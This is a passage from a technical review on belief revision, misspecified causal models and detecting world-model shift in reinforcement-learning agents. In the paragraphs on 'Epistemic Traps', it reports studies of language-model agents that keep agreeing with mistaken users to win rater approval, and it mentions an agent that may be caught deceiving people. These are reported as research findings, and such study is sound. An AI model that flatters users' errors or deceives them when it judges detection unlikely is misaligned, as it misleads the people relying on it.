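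Ranks therefore need justification as well. Delgrande and Levesque's earlier paper, *Belief Revision with Sensing and Fallible Actions*, ranks every new failure as less plausible than anything the agent has considered so far. Under that rule, a failure of the first toggle would have rank 1 and a failure of the second would have rank 2. The agent would then blame the first toggle, even though nothing about light switches supports that conclusion.

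Researchers have suggested several ways to obtain the ordering. Boutilier argues that designers find it easier to judge which events are likely than to rank entire states of the world, and in the archive case a company's records could show how often people edit scripts. Huber measures a rank by how many independent, barely reliable sources it would take to make the agent give up its disbelief, though real sources are rarely independent. Goldszmidt and Pearl derive ranks from if-then rules by giving each world the lowest rank, and so the greatest plausibility, that the rules allow. This always produces a single ranking for ordinary rules, but in causal networks two conflicting rules are enough to leave more than one possible ranking.

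Another reply is that evidence soon outweighs a poor prior. In the archive case, cutting the prior by a factor of 100 means the agent first considers a changed script more likely than not after the fourth empty archive instead of the second. That is a good answer for an agent that can repeat its observations without doing much harm, but here the agent could lose two servers' logs during the delay.

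### Estimates made before a shift

Even carefully measured probabilities can mislead an agent after its environment changes. Suppose the agent assumes that the script is either permanently changed or permanently unchanged, and starts with a 1% prior that it is changed. Three successful runs reduce that probability to about 0.001%. If somebody then edits the script, three empty archives raise the probability to only 6%, because the agent still counts the runs from before the edit as evidence against a change.

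A simple remedy is to allow for a 1% chance of an edit before every run. However many times the script has worked, the agent then starts the next run with at least a 1% probability that it has been edited, and reaches about 98% after three empty archives. The designer still has to choose the rate of edits, and a rate measured when one careful administrator maintained the script will be too low once every team can edit it.

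The probabilities within each model can also become outdated. Suppose the agent moves to newer servers, 60% of which have no old logs, but still uses its old figure of 5%. After three empty archives, it is 98% sure that the script has changed, so it would abandon a script that works. With the correct figure, and the same 90% chance of an empty archive if the script has changed, the probability of a changed script would be about 3%.

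An agent can guard against this by including models of the new conditions among its candidates, such as one in which most servers have no old logs. But its designer has to think of these models, and Bayesian updating can't choose among the candidates if they all rule out what the agent observes.

### What the top explanation leaves out

After one empty archive, the most plausible model, with a probability of 85%, is that the script is unchanged. An agent that keeps only this model believes that the script is safe and ignores the 15% chance that the model is wrong. If it runs the script on the second server, it has about a 14% chance of deleting that server's logs.

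Discarding the alternatives can also prevent an agent from recovering after a faulty observation. *Belief change with noisy sensing in the situation calculus* (Ma, Liu and Miller, 2012) describes an agent in Room 1 of a two-room building with both lights off. The agent considers this possible, but finds it more plausible that it is in Room 2 with both lights on. Its light sensor wrongly reports that the light is on. Shapiro and colleagues' method removes every history that conflicts with a sensor reading, so the agent discards the true possibility. When another sensor correctly reports that the agent is in Room 1, it has no possibilities left.

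Ma and colleagues lower the plausibility of conflicting situations instead of removing them. The second report then makes the true situation the most plausible, and the agent recovers. Ma and colleagues prove that if sensor errors are rare, and accurate readings would be enough to identify the true situation, the agent's beliefs will be correct almost all the time in the long run. Delgrande and Levesque keep alternatives for the same reason. Their agent assumes that each toggle worked, but if it sees that the light is off, it can reconsider the possibility that one failed.

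Keeping the alternative explanations helps an agent correct its beliefs later, but it doesn't make the next action safer if the agent plans only for the worlds at rank 0. After one empty archive, such an agent would still run the script on the second server, even though it holds "the script deletes files" just one rank below. To avoid the loss, it has to check what its plan would do under the less plausible explanations too, and weigh any harm by the probability of the explanation that predicts it.

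## Surprises that no model under consideration can explain

An agent can get a result that none of its models allows, even if it has kept every alternative it has thought of. Suppose the agent with the log servers has listed forty old logs, run its script and found the archive empty. In every model it believes in, the script always moves such files, so the result has probability zero and Bayes' rule can't update the agent's beliefs. Nor can the rule bring in another model, because a model that starts with a probability of zero stays there whatever the evidence. Halpern and colleagues give their agent fallback beliefs for this case.

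### Beliefs held in reserve

Their agent knows how often each context occurs, but not which set of structural equations is true. An observation o consists of an intervention and the values the agent sees afterwards, such as running the script and finding the archive empty. For any model M, the agent can work out π(M, o), the probability of o if M is true.

Instead of one probability distribution over models, the agent has a conditional probability system. This contains a distribution μ_F for every non-empty set F of models drawn from the full set E. The distribution for E itself represents the agent's current beliefs. Each of the others represents what it would believe on learning that the true model was in F. The distributions must satisfy two conditions:

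- CP1: μ_F(F) = 1. The agent treats what it has learned as fact.
- CP2: μ_F(H) = μ_G(H) × μ_F(G), whenever H is part of G and G is part of F. This is the ordinary rule for multiplying conditional probabilities.

If the agent gives G a positive probability, CP2 determines what it must believe after learning G. If it gives G a probability of zero, both sides of the equation are zero whatever μ_G contains. The agent's current beliefs therefore do not constrain what it will believe after a complete surprise, so the designer has to choose those later beliefs.

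After observing o, the agent discards every model that could not have produced it. For each set F of surviving models, it then calculates

μ_F^o(M) = μ_F(M) π(M, o) / Σ μ_F(M′) π(M′, o), where the sum covers every model M′ in F

This applies Bayes' rule to the reserve beliefs as well as the current ones. Suppose the agent is certain that its script moves files to the archive. Its reserve beliefs give a 70% probability that the script deletes the files and a 30% probability that it sends them to a different folder on half of the servers. The agent then finds the archive empty, which rules out its current model. The reserve models get weights of 0.70 × 1 and 0.30 × 0.5, so the agent is now 82% sure that the script deletes files.

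A conditional probability system on a finite set of models works much like Spohn's ranks, except that each level has its own probabilities. But if no model in E could have produced the observation, the sum is zero and the formula fails, just as Bayes' rule did.

### The cobra bounty and the sunrise ritual

Halpern and colleagues use this framework to study an agent's long-run behaviour. They define a steady state as a set of beliefs and an action, where the action is the best one given the beliefs, counting both its immediate payoff and the value of what the agent expects to learn, and nothing the agent can observe after taking it changes those beliefs.

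In a well-known story from British India, a governor offers money for dead cobras. Local people start breeding cobras to collect it, some of the snakes escape, and the city has more of them than before. The true equations are

Snakes = 1 − Hunting + 2 × Breeding

Utility = −2 × Snakes − Bounty × Hunting

A bounty leads people both to hunt and to breed. The governor's model leaves out breeding.

| Policy | Governor's prediction | What happens |
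|---|---|---|
| No bounty | Snakes 1, utility −2 | Snakes 1, utility −2 |
| Bounty | Snakes 0, utility −1 | Snakes 2, utility −5 |

The governor offers the bounty because he prefers an outcome worth −1 to one worth −2. His model can't explain the plague of cobras that follows, so he turns to his reserve beliefs, cancels the bounty and reaches a steady state. This works out well partly because Halpern and colleagues assume that his reserve beliefs assign probability 1 to the true model. If he had attributed the plague to a shortage of hunters under his reserve model, he might have raised the bounty.

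Their other story has no surprise. An imaginary tribe, the Aitions, perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe that the sun would not rise without it. They expect a utility of 9 from performing the ritual and 0 from skipping it. The sun rises each day, as it would have anyway. Skipping the ritual once would refute their model, but they are certain of the model and see nothing to learn from the experiment, so the ritual and the false belief form a steady state.

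A perfect record of predictions is therefore weak evidence that an agent has the right causal model. Suppose the agent with the log servers always waits ten minutes before running its script, because it wrongly believes the script would fail otherwise. Its predictions will all come true. The mistake does little harm until the agent has to act quickly, for example because a disk is about to fill up.

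Halpern and colleagues prove that in a deterministic setting, where the context never varies, the agent's behaviour always converges to a steady state if the agent breaks ties between equally good actions consistently and E contains the true model. The agent may currently give that model a probability of zero. The proof works because an observation can change the agent's current beliefs only by ruling out a model, and there are finitely many models to rule out. The theorem guarantees stable behaviour but not true beliefs, since the Aitions meet all its conditions and still hold false beliefs.

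### When every candidate is wrong

An agent's behaviour may never settle when chance is involved. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly chooses left or right and either wins or loses. The agent considers two models, both of which are wrong.

| | Chance of winning on the right | Chance of winning on the left |
|---|---|---|
| "Right is better" | 75% | 50% |
| "Left is better" | 50% | 75% |
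| Truth | 50% | 50% |

Suppose the agent starts on the right. It wins half the time, which is what "left is better" predicts for that side, so it eventually moves to the left. There it also wins half the time, as "right is better" predicts, so it moves back, and it keeps switching forever. Each pair of one win and one loss on the right multiplies the odds of "left is better" by 4/3. If wins and losses alternate, an agent that was 90% sure of "right is better" will change its mind after sixteen tries.

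Neither model rules out a win or a loss, so the agent never turns to its reserve beliefs. The switching doesn't hurt the agent here because both sides have the same payoff. But the agent always expects to win at least 62.5% of the time and wins only 50%. Bayes' rule doesn't correct this overestimate because it only compares the candidate models with each other. If the agent had initially given the true model a one-in-a-million probability, it would typically have come to believe that model after about two hundred tries.

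Economists analyse such agents with a concept that Esponda and Pouzo introduced in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, and it believes only in the candidate models that best fit the data its own strategy produces. Those are the models that minimise

Σ σ(a) × D(true outcomes of a ‖ outcomes of a under the model), summed over all actions a

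Here σ(a) is how often the agent takes action a. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's true probability to its probability under the model. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium of this kind. In the left-right game, the only equilibrium is to choose each side half the time, where both models fit equally well. The theory assumes that at least one candidate model gives a positive probability to every outcome that can occur, so it does not cover a surprise like the governor's.

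One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples shows how a wrong belief about an action can survive unlimited data. An instructor praises students after good performances and criticises them after bad ones. Each performance is independent of the last, so neither response has any effect. But the instructor assumes that, without praise or criticism, a student would perform about as well as before. Above-average performances average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, while the performances that follow them average out at the mean. The instructor concludes that praise lowers performance by 0.8 standard deviations and, by the same reasoning, that criticism raises it by the same amount. More data strengthens this belief. An agent that restarts a server whenever it is unusually slow could make the same mistake and conclude that restarting speeds it up.

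*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models. Its agent either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects them, and then learns whether a rater approves. The agent wrongly assumes that the approval rates for the two actions add up to 100%. Suppose agreeing wins approval 60% of the time and correcting 90%. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval, infers that correcting would get only 40%, and keeps agreeing. If both rates are below 50%, the agent alternates, because whichever action it takes does badly and makes the other look better. It is sure to settle on correcting the user only if correcting wins approval more than 50% of the time and agreeing less than 50%.

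Six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were tested on a ten-by-ten grid of approval rates. Each run had 50 steps, and the model could see its ten most recent results. The models were almost always honest where the theory predicts honesty, and they switched back and forth when both rates were low. The switching is weak support for the theory, because an agent that simply tried something else after each failure would do the same.

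Another of their results concerns agents whose models all underestimate how risky an action is. They derive it for an agent that may be caught deceiving people, but it applies equally to the log script. Suppose archiving a server's logs with the script is worth 10, a slower but safe method is worth 9, and losing the logs is worth −10. The script is then worth using only if it loses logs less than 5% of the time. If the agent's models allow a loss rate of at most 3%, its best-fitting estimate can't rise above 3%, so it will keep using the script even if the true rate is 40%.

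*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) analyses an agent that compares its model with a rival and switches according to how well each fits the data. The agent can therefore abandon its model without first seeing an observation that the model rules out. In the left-right game, this comparison would lead the agent to the true model if that were the rival, but somebody would still have to supply that rival.

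### Allowing for the unforeseen

The agents so far are always sure that the truth lies among the models they currently believe in, however often they have been wrong before. Halpern and colleagues also describe an introspective agent, which suspects that it is missing something but can't say what. It has an estimate ξ(a) of the chance that action a will produce something inexplicable, and a single number v* for the value of such a discovery:

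value of a = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × value of a if nothing inexplicable happens

A further function updates ξ after each observation, and in a steady state ξ must also stop changing.

This could free the Aitions from their ritual, but only if they valued discovery highly. Suppose they weight each day's utility at 90% of the previous day's, so performing the ritual forever is worth 90. If they saw a 5% chance that skipping it once would bring a surprise, and no chance that performing it would, they would skip it only if v* was above 261. Halpern and colleagues note that the unknown becomes attractive only when the known options are poor.

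A high v* can also make an agent reckless. Suppose the agent with the log servers can run its script on the next server, test it on a worthless file, or wait. The table gives invented figures for each option and the option's total value at three settings of v*.

| Option | Chance of the inexplicable | Value otherwise | v* = 100 | v* = 0 | v* = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the script on real logs | 20% | 10 | 28 | 8 | −12 |
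| Test it on a worthless file | 10% | 9 | 18.1 | 8.1 | −1.9 |
| Wait | 0% | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

When v* is 100, the agent runs the script on real logs because that option is most likely to surprise it. When v* is 0, it chooses the test, and when v* is −100, it waits. If it always waits, it learns no more than the Aitions do.

The formula causes this problem by using the same v* for every action. When no model can explain an outcome, v* replaces the whole payoff, including any damage. A strange result that destroys a server's logs therefore counts the same as one that destroys a worthless file, even though the agent could learn as much from the file and lose nothing of value. A designer could give each action its own v* and set it low for actions that nobody can undo. The designer would need to know what each action puts at risk, but wouldn't have to predict the surprise.

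The agent also has to decide what to believe once it has discovered a new possibility. In 2013, Karni and Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) expresses it as follows, for any two events A and B that the agent already knew about:

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

Suppose an agent finds an archive empty and thinks that either there were no old logs (80%) or the connection dropped (20%). It then learns that clean-up jobs exist and assigns a 50% probability to one being responsible. The first two explanations fall to 40% and 10%, which keeps their ratio at four to one. The rule of preserving this ratio doesn't determine how much probability the new explanation should get.

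*Unforeseen Evidence* also points out that becoming aware of something can itself be informative. If the agent learned about the clean-up job from a notice that it runs only on servers with old logs, it should also lower the odds that there were no old logs. The rule gives no guidance after a surprise like the governor's, because the evidence has ruled out all the old models and left no ratios to preserve. According to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), Karni and Vierø extended their approach to agents who are aware of their own unawareness. Halpern and colleagues cite this extension as a parallel to their introspective agent.

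### How people repair their causal models

The number of possible causal models grows so fast with the number of components that no person could assign a probability to each. Three on-off components allow 25 models without loops, four allow 543 and five allow 29,281. Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2017), in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, propose that people hold just one model and repair it link by link. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, one plank at a time. In their proposal, people reconsider one link while holding the rest fixed, and stop after a few such steps. If the model has changed, they forget the evidence that led to the change and start collecting evidence again.

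Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014) had proposed a different procedure, "win-stay, lose-sample". Here too, a person holds one model and is more likely to reconsider it the more surprising the latest result is. But the person then draws a replacement from all possible models, in proportion to how probable each is given all the evidence so far, so the new model may look nothing like the old one.

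Bramley and colleagues tested these ideas with simulated devices made of three or four components. Participants fixed some components on or off, watched what the others did, and drew arrows to show which caused which. In the first experiment, 120 people recruited online studied ten devices, with six or eight tests on each. They had to redraw the whole model after every test without seeing their previous drawing, so that the researchers would not mistake laziness for commitment to an old model. In the second, 111 students studied three-component devices without knowing how reliable the connections were. The analysis also included 139 people from an earlier study.

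Participants changed their models less than they would have if they had sampled a new model from the probabilities each time. The table shows the average number of links that changed from one drawing to the next in the first experiment.

| | Participants | Fresh draw from the probabilities | Random drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three components | 0.92 | 1.47 | 1.99 |
| Four components | 1.69 | 2.94 | 3.96 |

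The more successful participants made smaller changes. On four-component devices, those who clearly beat chance changed 1.4 links on average, and the others changed 2.4. This doesn't show that making smaller changes causes success, since people who were guessing would also have changed more links.

Link-by-link repair fitted the drawings best across all 370 people, but the best fit varied from person to person. Win-stay, lose-sample fitted best for 102 people and link-by-link repair for 85. For another 80, the best fit was a simpler habit of drawing an arrow from whatever they had switched on to whatever lit up. Exact Bayesian reasoning fitted best for fewer than 30. The evidence that people hold a single model is therefore stronger than the evidence about how they change it.

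We can also learn little from the experiments about surprises like the governor's. Components sometimes lit up by chance and connections sometimes failed, so every result was possible under every model. The true model was always one that participants could draw, and a device never changed while somebody was studying it.

Repairing his model one link at a time would have worked fairly well for the governor. To reach the true model, he has to add two links, from the bounty to breeding and from breeding to snakes, and neither improves his predictions without the other. But he can explain the extra cobras with one link directly from the bounty to snakes. Participants often made a similar mistake, adding a direct link where the influence passed through a third component. With this repair, the governor would correctly cancel the bounty, but he would not think of keeping it and banning cobra farms,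 because his model would still leave out breeding.

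## Detecting and repairing a learned world model that no longer fits

A world model learned by a neural network has no separate links or laws, so the agent can't repair it by adding a link, as the governor could, or by weakening a single law, as Varzinczak's methods do. But the network makes a prediction at every step, so the agent can check each prediction against what happens and retrain the network on new experience when the predictions get worse.

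### How a world model predicts

Several of the experiments below use DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that learns a world model and a policy together. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, explain how the model works. At each step t, it combines a memory of the past, h, with a compact code for the present situation, z. The new memory depends on the old memory, the old code and the agent's last action a:

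h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

The model then computes the code for the present moment twice. It first uses its memory alone, which gives a prediction. It then uses both its memory and the new observation, such as a camera image or the angles of a robot's joints. Other parts of the network turn the code into expected sensor readings and an expected reward.

A world model can predict many steps ahead without new observations by taking its own predictions as input. DreamerV3 trains its policy largely on these imagined sequences. This greatly reduces the amount of real experience it needs, but an error in the world model can become an error in the policy.

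Researchers measure the model's error in two main ways. Domberg and Schildbach predict the next 15 steps, wait for the real ones, and average the absolute difference over all steps and sensor variables. They do the same for the reward. The other measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the code the model predicts for the present step and the code it computes after seeing the observation. This divergence is large when the observation differs greatly from what the model predicted, and DreamerV3 already calculates it during training.

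### Improbable outcomes and changed beliefs

Shannon surprise measures how improbable an observation is under a model. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) points out that if the model assumes readings follow a bell curve around its prediction, this surprise is proportional to the squared prediction error, apart from an added constant. An agent that raises an alarm at every large error therefore treats improbability as evidence that the world has changed.

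This fails for a dartboard, an example from the same paper, just as it does for a lottery draw. Suppose the board has 1,000 equal squares and darts land on it uniformly at random. Every throw has a Shannon surprise of about 10 bits, so an agent with an alarm threshold of 8 bits would raise the alarm at every throw, and with a threshold of 12 bits it never would. If a new player then takes over and hits only the left half, the agent's model still assigns each square a probability of one in a thousand. Each throw therefore still scores about 10 bits, and no threshold can reveal the change.

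An agent that keeps track of rival models would notice that the darts keep landing in the left half. If it starts with a 1% probability that the player always hits that half, each dart that lands there doubles the odds, and after ten darts the agent is 91% sure. Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs, as the divergence between its beliefs before and after. *Neural surprise in somatosensory Bayesian learning* calls the improbability of an outcome "puzzlement" and the change in belief "enlightenment".

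If an agent is certain of one model, its beliefs can't change, so its Bayesian surprise stays at zero however badly the model predicts. The divergence between DreamerV3's two codes measures a change in belief about the present situation, not about how the world works. On the dartboard, a perfect model's first code would cover all 1,000 squares and its second would pick out one, so the divergence would be about 10 bits on every throw. In a noisy environment, an agent has to know how much error is normal before it can treat an error as a sign of change.

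### Adding up the evidence for a change

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) compares each error with recent ones. The agent records the error once every 100 frames of the simulation. It subtracts the mean of a trailing window of 100 earlier values and divides by their standard deviation to get a standardised error z. The window leaves out the latest few values, so a sudden jump does not immediately count as normal.

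The agent then applies the CUSUM test, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total S:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

The slack k is the amount of excess error the agent ignores at each step, and h is the total it tolerates. Yang sets k to 0.5 and h to 8. The table shows four cases, assuming a constant baseline.

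| Standardised error | Running total | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 at every step | Stays at 0, since 0.4 is below the slack | Never |
| 1 at every step | Rises by 0.5 per step | Step 17 |
| 2.5 at every step | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | Step 5 |
| 6 once, then 0 | Jumps to 5.5, then falls by 0.5 per step | Never |

Domberg and Schildbach use a simpler rule that raises an alarm when the error in the sensor readings or in the reward is more than three standard deviations from its recent average. It would react to the single error of 6, which may come from stumbling over a stone, and would miss a steady error of 2.5. CUSUM is better suited to detecting a lasting change because it responds to errors that persist.

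Yang's test suddenly doubled gravity for a simulated walking figure. In each of three runs, the alarm went off 200 to 1,000 frames after the change. There were no false alarms before it, even though the agent was still learning and its errors were drifting.

Because the baseline moves, the agent can miss a slow deterioration. If a motor loses a little strength every hour, the error and the baseline rise together, and the running total may never grow. Yang leaves gradual changes to future work.

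Averaging can hide a sudden change as well. Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the rear wheels of a model car, which made it skid in corners and cut its reward by about 20%. The average error in its sensor readings barely moved, although the error for one variable, the car's turning rate, rose sharply. If twenty variables each had a typical error of 1 and one of them jumped to 5, the average would only rise to 1.2. The agent could test every variable separately, but then it would have twenty chances of a false alarm at each step.

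### An alarm without a tuned threshold

Whoever chooses a threshold needs some idea of how large the changes will be, which is awkward if the point is to catch changes that nobody foresaw. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, let the model set its own limit. They calculate the code for the present situation from the memory and the image together (the full code), from the memory alone, from the image alone, and from neither. Writing D for the divergence, the agent raises an alarm when

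D(full ‖ memory only) > D(full ‖ neither) − D(full ‖ image only)

The left side measures how far the memory-based prediction was from the full code. The right side, the limit, measures how much closer the image alone comes to the full code than a guess based on nothing. If that guess is 12 units away and the image alone is 4 units away, the limit is 8. In a familiar world the memory predicts well, and the left side might be 2. If the cars in a video game suddenly turn invisible, it might jump to 15, above the limit. An image can also be so strange that it is worse than no information. The limit is then negative, which triggers the alarm immediately because a divergence is never below zero.

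In the dartboard example, the memory provides no information and the image fully determines the result, so both sides are about 10 bits. A perfect model would not trigger an alarm, but it would have no margin.

Zollicoffer and colleagues used DreamerV2 to train agents in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robot tasks. They then changed the rules or appearance of each environment and ran 300 episodes without retraining the agents. In unchanged environments, their detector had a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. RIQN, an earlier detector with hand-tuned settings, had rates of 17% to 43% on the four Atari games.

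The new detector caught many visible changes, such as the invisible cars, almost immediately, but it took much longer to catch some subtler ones. When a boxer in one game lost the use of an arm, the detector took 53 steps on average, while a simple comparison of predicted and actual pixels took only 23. When a four-legged robot's damping was altered, the delay was 90 to 113 steps, and the anomaly scores separated the changed world from the old one barely better than chance. Even when a detector has a low false-alarm rate, the absence of an alarm therefore does not guarantee that the world model still fits.

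The detector also flagged parts of the old world that the agent had never explored. In one grid world where the goal stopped working, the detector classified only 49% of steps correctly, apparently because it reacted to unfamiliar views of a door. Training the agent from both sides of the door raised this to 91%. An agent has reason to be careful both when the world has changed and when it enters an unexplored area, but it should repair its model differently. For an unexplored area, it needs more data, and its old data about everywhere else is still good.

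### Keep the data, discard it or start again

DreamerV3 stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it. After a change, the buffer is full of records from a world that no longer exists. Yang compares three responses:

- Keep everything and carry on training.
- Discard the old data, by cutting the buffer from about 150,000 records to the newest 10,000.
- Restart the dynamics model, by wiping the part of the network that predicts what happens next. The agent keeps its policy and the part that interprets observations.

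The task in every run was to make a two-legged figure walk. Yang trained one agent, saved a checkpoint, and then either doubled gravity or halved the strength of the motors. Yang ran each response three times with different random seeds. To compare only the responses, Yang triggered each one at the known moment of the change instead of relying on the alarm. The table gives the average return (total reward per episode).

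| Change | Frames since the change | Keep everything | Discard old data | Restart dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 323 | 171 |
| | Next 60,000 | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Motors halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 278 | 183 |
| | Next 60,000 | 173 | 467 | 440 |

The agent that kept all its data never recovered, because it went on fitting its model to a mixture of data from before and after the change. Restarting the model caused a second collapse while it learned from scratch, but the agent then caught up. Discarding old data avoided the second collapse, and the agent recovered just as well when Yang let the detector trigger the discarding after gravity doubled. Even the best response, however, had regained only about half of the original return of around 900.

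When gravity rose by only half, the ranking reversed. The agent that kept all its old data climbed back to about 900, while the one that discarded it levelled off at about 716. Most of the discarded data was still useful. These results come from a single task, and all the runs started from the same checkpoint, so they show little about how much the outcome depends on the robot or on its earlier training.

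A formula from Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, shows why the size of the change matters. Suppose an agent wants to estimate one number, such as how far a joint moves for a given motor command. It has n_o old measurements and n_f fresh ones, each with noise variance σ², and the change has moved the true value by M. If it gives the old measurements a weight β, its expected squared error is

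β²M² + β²σ²/n_o + (1 − β)²σ²/n_f

The first term is the harm from outdated data, and the other two are the harm from noise. The best weight is

β = (σ²/n_f) / (M² + σ²/n_o + σ²/n_f)

With 100 old measurements, 10 new ones and a noise variance of 1, the old data should get 91% of the weight if nothing has changed. The share falls to 50% if M is 0.3 and 9% if M is 1.

The study tested the same walking figure with five seeds per condition. One agent sampled from everything it had stored, and another sampled only from its newest 10,000 records. A third used WMAR, a method that preserves a broader range of past experience.

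| What happened to the motors | Keep everything | Newest 10,000 | Varied sample (WMAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lost half their strength for good | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One failed for good | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Strength kept halving and returning | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| Nothing | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Forgetting helped after a large permanent change and hurt in the other two conditions. In further runs, keeping only the newest 10,000 records worked better than keeping everything once the motors had lost half their strength, but worse at a 40% loss. On a second simulated body, a running cheetah, forgetting again helped after permanent damage and hurt when the old conditions came back. With a different learning algorithm, TD-MPC2, forgetting hurt just as clearly under recurring changes but brought no measurable benefit after damage.

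The varied sample did at least as well as the other two in all three conditions with a change, although on the cheetah it did worse than forgetting after permanent damage. Keeping a varied sample resembles the advice to keep less plausible explanations in reserve, since an agent that still has records of the old world can easily go back to modeling it.

Detecting a change was easier than deciding how to respond to it. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that uses only a robot's movements to estimate how large a change was and whether the oldest records are also the most outdated. When the robot permanently lost half its motor strength, the program detected the loss one episode later in all five runs, but recommended the better response in only three. It was right on 19 of 24 recorded histories. It also worked in retrospect from the complete record, which an agent in the middle of a change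 doesn't have.

### Changing as few mechanisms as possible

According to Yang, discarding data worked because doubling gravity changed how the body moves but not how sensor readings relate to its posture, so the agent could keep the part of its network that interprets those readings. This is a rough version of the more general sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. According to *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of the causal mechanisms behind it, where a mechanism is the probability of a variable given its direct causes.

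The paper's example is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have a different mix of altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both. An agent that has learned how high the stations are and how warm it is at a given height needs to relearn only the first when it moves from one country to the other. If it had instead learned how warm the stations are and how high a station with a given temperature is, it would have to relearn both.

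The log server example works the same way. Suppose 95% of the old machines held old logs, and the script fills the archive on 98% of the machines with old logs. The agent then moves to newer machines, only 40% of which hold old logs.

| What the agent has learned | Old machines | Newer machines |
|---|---|---|
| *In causal order* | | |
| Probability of old logs | 95% | 40% |
| Probability that the archive fills, given old logs | 98% | 98% |
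| *In reverse order* | | |
| Probability that the archive fills | 93% | 39% |
| Probability that there were old logs, given an empty archive | 28% | 1% |

Only one thing about the world has changed, so an agent with the causal version corrects one number and keeps trusting its script, while every number in the reverse version is now wrong. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) found that a causal model adapts much faster when the change affects the cause, as it does here.

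The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is a counterpart of minimal change that applies to mechanisms instead of facts. An agent that follows it prefers to explain forty missing logs by one changed script, because it counts the script as one change, however many logs were affected. Unlike minimal change, which is a rule about beliefs, the hypothesis is a claim about the world, so it can be false. For example, an operating-system upgrade might alter the script, the clean-up job and the directory listing on the same night.

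As with Dalal's distance, the count depends on the choice of variables. When a finger pushes a cube, two positions change, but so do a great many pixels. If the camera moves, every pixel may change. Almost no change is sparse when described in pixels, and learning better variables from raw images is still a research problem.

Researchers can also use the hypothesis to discover what causes what. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) scores each possible causal diagram by how many of its mechanisms would have had to change across many environments, and picks the diagram with the fewest changes. For the two kinds of server, "old logs cause a full archive" needs one change and the reverse needs two.

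The practical benefit of building causal structure into a world model is less certain. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with and without a causal diagram on the same data. The diagram made no difference to errors in unfamiliar conditions when the agents could observe the whole environment, but it did limit the spread of errors when they could observe only part of it.

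An agent can consider several explanations of which mechanism changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats each possible shift as an intervention on a causal model and gives the agent a joint belief about the state of the world and which shift has occurred. This applies the plausibility approach to mechanisms. The method requires an existing causal model, which an ordinary neural world model doesn't provide.

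### What a robust agent must have learned

The theorem by Richens and Everitt gives a reason to expect causal knowledge in any agent that copes well with many shifts, whether or not somebody built it in. They measure performance by regret, the amount by which an agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible. Their shifts are interventions that alter the value of a variable by a fixed rule, and random mixtures of such interventions. For almost all decision tasks of the kind they consider, they prove three things:

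- If the agent chooses optimally under every such shift, its choices determine the causal diagram and all the probabilities for everything that affects its utility.
- If its regret is never more than a small amount δ, its choices determine an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ. Some weak causal links may be missing from it.
- In the other direction, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find choices with low regret.

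The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a doctor should treat a patient whenever the probability of a disease is at least 30%. An observer wants to know how common the disease is among ordinary patients, p, and can only watch what the doctor decides. The observer describes a series of wards in which a fraction q of the patients certainly have the disease and the rest are ordinary. The probability of disease on such a ward is

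q + (1 − q)p

If an optimal doctor starts to treat when q reaches 12.5%, then p must be 20%. The observer can work out which variables affect which by describing other changes, such as a drug that suppresses one symptom. A slightly suboptimal doctor might switch a little too early or too late, and the observer's estimates would be off by a corresponding amount.

The doctor knows how each ward differs from an ordinary one. This makes the task easier, so the theorem also covers agents that do equally well without being told. But it applies only to agents that adapt at once, without retraining. Yang's walking figure instead learned to cope with doubled gravity over tens of thousands of frames, and the theorem does not show that this kind of learning requires causal knowledge. An agent that adapts by retraining may look robust afterwards and still be helpless when the next change begins.

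*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to decisions that affect the environment, so it covers agents that move files or handle tools.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens a different condition. The agent only has to do well on average, and it may choose at random. Its tasks are bets, such as choosing between "at most 90 of the next 100 runs of the script will succeed" and "more than 90 will" before running the script. If an agent bets well on enough questions like this, its policy must encode approximately correct transition probabilities. In one version of the bound, an average regret of 2% on bets about 1,000 attempts limits the average error in those probabilities to about 0.085, ignoring a small term that shrinks as the number of attempts grows.

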